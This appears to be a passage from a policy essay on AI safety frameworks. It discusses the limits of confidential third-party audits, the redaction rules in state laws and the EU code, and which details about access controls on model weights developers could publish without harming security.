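Confidential audits have two more serious limits. First, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the two, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Second, the auditor needs a precise claim to test. If a company leaves the details out of its framework, the auditor can describe what the company does but can't find that it broke a commitment.

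Redaction handles the second problem better than vague wording does. All three state laws let a developer redact published documents to protect its cybersecurity if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as security allows and keeps the originals for five years. A developer could write "access expires within two hours" in its framework and black out the number. The public would know that a limit existed, and an auditor could hold the developer to it. The EU code similarly lets signatories remove sensitive details from the public summary while the AI Office sees the full report.

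A developer could publish some facts without redaction: whether access to weights expires, whether the limit is under a day or under a month, whether a second person approves each request, and whether an outsider has tested these controls. Anthropic has already published whether access expires and whether a second person approves each request, so it evidently judged that this information wouldn't help an attacker much. Another developer would need a more specific reason than security for withholding it.
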